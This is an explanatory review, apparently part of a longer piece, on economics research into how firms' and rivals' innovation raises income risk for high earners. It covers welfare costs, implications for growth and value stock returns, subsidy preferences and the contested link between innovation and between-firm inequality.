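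The ranking seems the most likely explanation. Running the 2021 analysis on the 2025 sample with both rankings would settle the question, but nobody has published that test. Until someone does, the claim that a firm's own innovation puts its best-paid employees' income at risk is much less certain than the claim about rivals' innovation.

### Technology that replaces or changes tasks

A bookkeeper can lose her job when a rival firm's patent draws customers away from her employer, even if the patent has nothing to do with bookkeeping. Technology can also affect her directly by doing her tasks or changing how she does them. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Bryan Seegmiller, 2023, last revised November 2025) studies these direct effects.

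Kogan, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Song used the language model GPT-4 to sort each occupation's tasks into routine and nonroutine. They then compared the task descriptions with the text of breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. They call a technology labor-saving for an occupation if it relates to the routine tasks and labor-augmenting if it relates to the nonroutine ones. The earnings records run from 1978 to 2016 and follow workers even when they change employers or occupations.

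Labor-saving technology lowers the earnings of workers already in the affected jobs. The losses are similar for younger and older workers and for those with high and low pay relative to their peers. They appear in both blue-collar and white-collar work. More than half of the average loss comes from workers becoming more likely to change employers and take a sharp pay cut.

Labor-augmenting technology increases employment and total pay in the affected jobs, but existing workers' earnings fall modestly while new entrants' earnings rise. The losses are concentrated among older, higher-paid and white-collar workers. This pattern is close to the 2021 model, in which a new method can make experience with the old one less valuable. It also suggests that obsolete skills remain a plausible cause of high earners' losses, although the 2025 model leaves them out.

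These estimates compare workers whose tasks are more and less exposed, so they exclude benefits that an entire industry shares. The authors also find that both kinds of technology raise earnings for other workers in the industry. This is consistent with the losses from rivals' innovation, because an industry's workers can gain on average while those at firms that fall behind lose.

In an earlier abstract, Kogan and colleagues say they extend the analysis to predict how artificial intelligence will affect earnings. The abstract of the November 2025 revision doesn't mention this extension, and neither abstract gives a figure for the predicted effect.

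## What does the risk imply for the value of human capital and for inequality?

A small chance of a large loss can reduce the value of a worker's human capital by far more than the average loss. In the 2021 version's model, a surge of innovation in an industry harms its skilled workers as much as losing 1.5% of their consumption for life. In the 2025 version's model, workers value innovation that improves existing products, but most would pay to avoid innovation that lets firms take over rivals' products. The evidence is weaker for an earlier claim that unequal innovation explains much of the rise in pay inequality between firms.

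### Why rare losses matter so much

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters more to people who have less to spend. The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how much more. The 2021 version sets it at 5, so halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth 2⁵, or 32, times as much to them. Their utility, a score for well-being, is then proportional to −1/c⁴, where c is consumption.

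Suppose a worker has a 1% chance of losing half of her consumption. Her average loss is only 0.5%. If her normal consumption is 1, the average of 1/c⁴ is:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/0.5⁴ = 0.99 + 0.16 = 1.15

A guaranteed consumption of 0.966 gives the same score, so the risk is as bad for her as a guaranteed loss of 3.4%, almost seven times the average loss.

In the June 2020 version, Kogan and colleagues applied this logic to top earners' estimated pay after rivals innovate. For a worker with risk aversion of 5, a one-standard-deviation increase in competitor innovation was as bad as a guaranteed loss of 11%, compared with 2.6% for a worker who cares only about the average. These figures seem to be based only on the distribution of five-year earnings, without savings or taxes. The 2021 version drops the figures and uses a model that includes both savings and taxes.

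### The cost to skilled workers

The workers in this calculation are the managers of the 2021 model, who represent the top 5% of earners. They can save at a real interest rate of 2% but cannot borrow. Because taxes are progressive, a manager whose pay halves loses only about 43% of her after-tax income. If she loses her job, she receives benefits equal to half the lowest managerial wage.

Kogan and colleagues then compare a worker's expected lifetime utility before and after innovation speeds up. The cost is the permanent percentage increase in consumption that would make her as well off as before:

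cost = 1/(1 − γ) × log(V before / V after)

Here γ is risk aversion and V is expected lifetime utility. The average skilled worker would need 1.5% more consumption for life to offset a one-standard-deviation increase in her industry's innovation. For someone who spends $150,000 a year, that is $2,250 a year. She would need 1.8% more if only competitors innovated more, and 0.3% more if only her own firm did.

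The industry figure is lower than the figure for competitors alone because the shock is smaller. In the model, the two firms' innovation rates move independently, so their average varies less than either rate does. A one-standard-deviation shock to the industry average therefore changes each firm's rate by less.

These costs come from a single change in the rate of innovation, but in the fitted model a period of rapid innovation lasts about 12 years on average, and the worker faces a higher risk of losing her job throughout. The ban on borrowing matters little, because almost all workers in the model keep their savings well above zero. The best-paid managers still face the largest costs.

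The own-firm cost is the least secure of the three because it depends entirely on the wider left tail that Green and colleagues don't report. The model slightly overstates the risk, because industry innovation raises the variance of top earners' pay growth by 0.125 in logarithms in the model, compared with 0.095 in the data. It also treats the whole spread of outcomes as uncertain, although some workers may foresee a loss and prepare for it.

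These figures all leave out the benefit that everyone gets when innovation makes the economy more productive, because the model expresses pay relative to total output. They therefore don't measure the overall effect of innovation on workers. The 1.5% is the loss from the added risk alone.

### Insurance and stock prices

Workers who face this risk should value an investment that pays off when their industry innovates. Kogan and colleagues measure the demand for such an investment by the change in marginal utility, the value to a worker of one more dollar. Marginal utility rises by 38 log points, or about 46%, after a one-standard-deviation increase in industry innovation. It rises by 43 log points when competitors innovate more and by 6 when the worker's own firm does.

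These numbers imply how much a skilled worker in the model would pay to insure against innovation in her industry. She would accept a Sharpe ratio as low as about −0.38 on an asset that closely tracks that innovation. The Sharpe ratio is an asset's average return above the safe interest rate, divided by the volatility of its return, and most investors want it to be positive as a reward for risk. If the asset's volatility were 20% a year, she would buy some of it even if it returned, on average, 7.6 percentage points a year less than a safe investment. This applies to a first small purchase, because each further purchase would reduce her exposure and therefore her willingness to pay.

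The authors use this result to help explain why growth firms, which investors value highly relative to their existing assets, have historically earned lower average stock returns than value firms, which have low valuations relative to their assets. If growth firms gain and value firms lose when technology advances, growth stocks provide some insurance against innovation, so investors who fear innovation would accept a lower return on them.

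Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2020) built a model of this kind in *Left Behind*. It matches the returns of growth and value firms only if marginal utility rises by about 50 log points after a technology shock. They got that rise by assuming, among other things, that people care about their consumption relative to others' and have risk aversion of 57. With standard preferences, someone with risk aversion of 57 would give up 8.9% of her consumption to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10%, while someone with risk aversion of 5 would give up 2.4%. The 2021 version produces most of the 50-log-point rise with risk aversion of 5, because workers can also lose their jobs to innovation.

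This makes the explanation more plausible, but doesn't establish it. Kogan and colleagues suggest that adding job loss to the 2020 model would let it match stock returns with moderate risk aversion, but they don't solve the combined model. Their own model has shocks to individual industries and no economy-wide risk. A software manager may want insurance against innovation in software, but an airline manager, who doesn't face that risk, could sell it to her cheaply. Stock prices would reflect the fear of innovation only if many investors faced the risk at the same time.

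The stock-market evidence has also weakened. The authors acknowledge that the returns of growth and value firms did not differ significantly in the decade before 2021. They point out that ten years is a short period for judging average returns, and that standard accounts omit many intangible assets, so firms can be wrongly classified as growth or value.

### Which innovation would workers pay for?

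The 2025 version includes the benefits of growth as well as the risk. Green and colleagues consider three subsidies, each large enough to raise economic growth by one percentage point for one year. The economy stays about 1% larger afterward, so workers whose pay kept up with it would give up 1% of their consumption in return for a subsidy. The authors calculate what share workers would actually give up over the next 20 years, assuming workers have a risk aversion of 4.

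| What the subsidy encourages | Average worker would pay | High earners would pay |
|---|---|---|
| All innovation | 0.86% | 0.7–0.8% (top fifth) |
| Improving a firm's existing products | 0.97% | Close to 1% |
| Taking over rivals' products and starting new firms | −0.35% | −2% to −4% (top tenth) |

A negative number means workers would pay to prevent the subsidy. On average, the risk from business stealing and new firms outweighs the 1% gain from growth. Workers at the 80th percentile of earnings would pay 1–2% to avoid the subsidy, and everyone above the 20th percentile would pay something.

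Part of the contrast arises because takeovers would have to increase proportionally much more than improvements to existing products. In the fitted model, a firm improves each product about 0.85 times a year, while rivals and new firms take over about 0.08 products per existing product a year. Each innovation raises productivity by about 7%, so an extra percentage point of growth requires roughly 0.14 more innovations per product a year. Firms could achieve this by improving their existing products about one-sixth more often, whereas achieving it through takeovers would nearly triple the rate at which firms lose products, from 0.08 to 0.22 a year. The third subsidy is therefore much more disruptive than the first, under which only about one in 11 innovations is a takeover.

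The calculation also assumes that workers spend all their pay. This probably exaggerates the cost for high earners, who could use savings to get through a period of lower pay. But the model's earnings are too stable, which understates the cost. The standard deviation of five-year earnings growth is 0.29 in the model and 0.57 in the data, and the largest losses are too rare in the model. Green and colleagues don't estimate which error is larger.

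The ranking of the subsidies is more reliable than the exact percentages because it follows from a basic feature of the model, which is that workers lose their jobs through takeovers, not through improvements by their own employer. But a government would struggle to subsidize one kind of innovation without the other, because the same research program can both improve a firm's own products and take customers from its rivals.

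### Do low earners gain from creative destruction?

Green and colleagues conclude that workers below the 20th percentile benefit from more business stealing and entry, because losing a poorly matched job gives them a chance at a better one.

These workers' positive willingness to pay for the subsidy may reflect only the 1% more growth it brings, since anyone whose losses from displacement were worth less than 1% would still favor it. Only a figure above 1% would show that displacement itself helped them, and the text gives no figure for this group.

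The earnings data also give little support to the claim. For workers in the bottom quarter, the pass-through from competitor innovation is zero in the model but 0.26 in the data, so gains from better matches in the model offset losses that real workers seem to suffer.

The June 2020 version gives another reason to doubt that displacement often moved low earners into better jobs. After competitors innovated, workers near the bottom of their firm's pay scale were less likely to leave and their average pay fell, while those above the median were more likely to leave. If moves to better jobs were common among low earners, they should have left more often and earned more.

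The model has no time out of work between jobs, so low earners in it never have to cover rent without a paycheck. This omission matters most for people with few savings. A model that included such gaps and matched the bottom quarter's losses might still find that some low earners gain, since faster growth benefits them too. But the current evidence that creative destruction hurts high earners is much stronger than the evidence that it helps low earners.

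### Risk and inequality

Inequality is how far apart people's pay is at one time, while risk is how uncertain one person's future pay is. If one manager earned $100,000 for life and another earned $200,000, neither would face any risk. If they traded salaries every few years without warning, both would face a large risk, but inequality would be the same.

Innovation can raise income risk while reducing inequality. If a highly paid manager loses her job because of a rival firm's patents, her risk was high, but her lower pay afterward may reduce inequality. So the finding that innovation makes top earners' pay riskier doesn't show that it makes pay more unequal.

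Earnings inequality includes differences in average pay between firms and differences in pay within a firm, such as between an executive and a clerk. Song, Price and colleagues (2019), in *Firming Up Inequality*, attributed a substantial part of the rise in US earnings inequality to growing differences in average pay between firms. Kogan and colleagues proposed innovation as one cause. Innovation increased during the 1990s, but most of the increase came from a small group of firms.

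The June 2020 version tests this idea with a simulation:

1. The authors use their quantile regressions to predict the full range of pay growth for each worker, given innovation by the worker's firm and its competitors.
2. They find where the worker's actual pay growth falls in that range, such as the 60th percentile.
3. They replace both innovation measures with the industry's average for that year and predict the range again.
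4. They give the worker the pay growth at the same percentile of the new range, and add it to past earnings.

For example, the 60th percentile might be a 4% raise at a highly innovative firm but a 2% raise if that firm had innovated only as much as the industry average. The simulation would give a worker at that percentile the 2% raise. The authors then compare simulated and actual inequality, separately for firms' average pay and for workers' pay relative to that average. They measure inequality by the gaps between the 95th percentile and the median and between the median and the 5th percentile.

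They conclude that the growing differences in innovation can account for "much of the increase in between-firm inequality" in recent decades. They find that both the higher level of innovation and its more unequal distribution contributed to inequality within firms. The abstract and introduction give no percentages. In a second simulation, they also held each industry's innovation at its 1980–1984 average and got similar results, which suggests that differences between firms mattered more than the overall increase.

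"Much of" is a strong claim given the size of the earnings effects. In the 2021 data, a firm at the 95th percentile of innovation is about 1.3 standard deviations above the median firm. At 1.4% per standard deviation, its workers' average pay would grow about 1.8% more over five years than pay at the median firm. Such gaps could explain a large part of a rise that took decades only if they lasted and built up from one period to the next.

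The simulation also measures between-firm inequality in an unusual way, grouping workers by their employer at the start of each five-year period even if they later leave. If a firm lays off half its staff and they find lower-paid jobs elsewhere, their new pay still reduces that firm's average. The simulation therefore counts part of the earnings workers lose after losing a job as inequality between firms, whereas *Firming Up Inequality* would assign their lower pay to the new employers. The authors also caution that such a decomposition doesn't necessarily show cause and effect.

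The claim became less prominent over time. It was a main finding in the June 2020 abstract, but the 2021 abstract omits it. The 2021 introduction repeats it and refers to an appendix, but the appendix issued with that version doesn't contain the simulation. Green and colleagues don't repeat the claim in their abstract, introduction or conclusion. They fit their model to each pay group's share of total earnings. The model's long-run distribution of pay is stable, so it isn't designed to explain why inequality rose. They describe creative destruction as a force that redistributes earnings, with high earners facing most of the losses.
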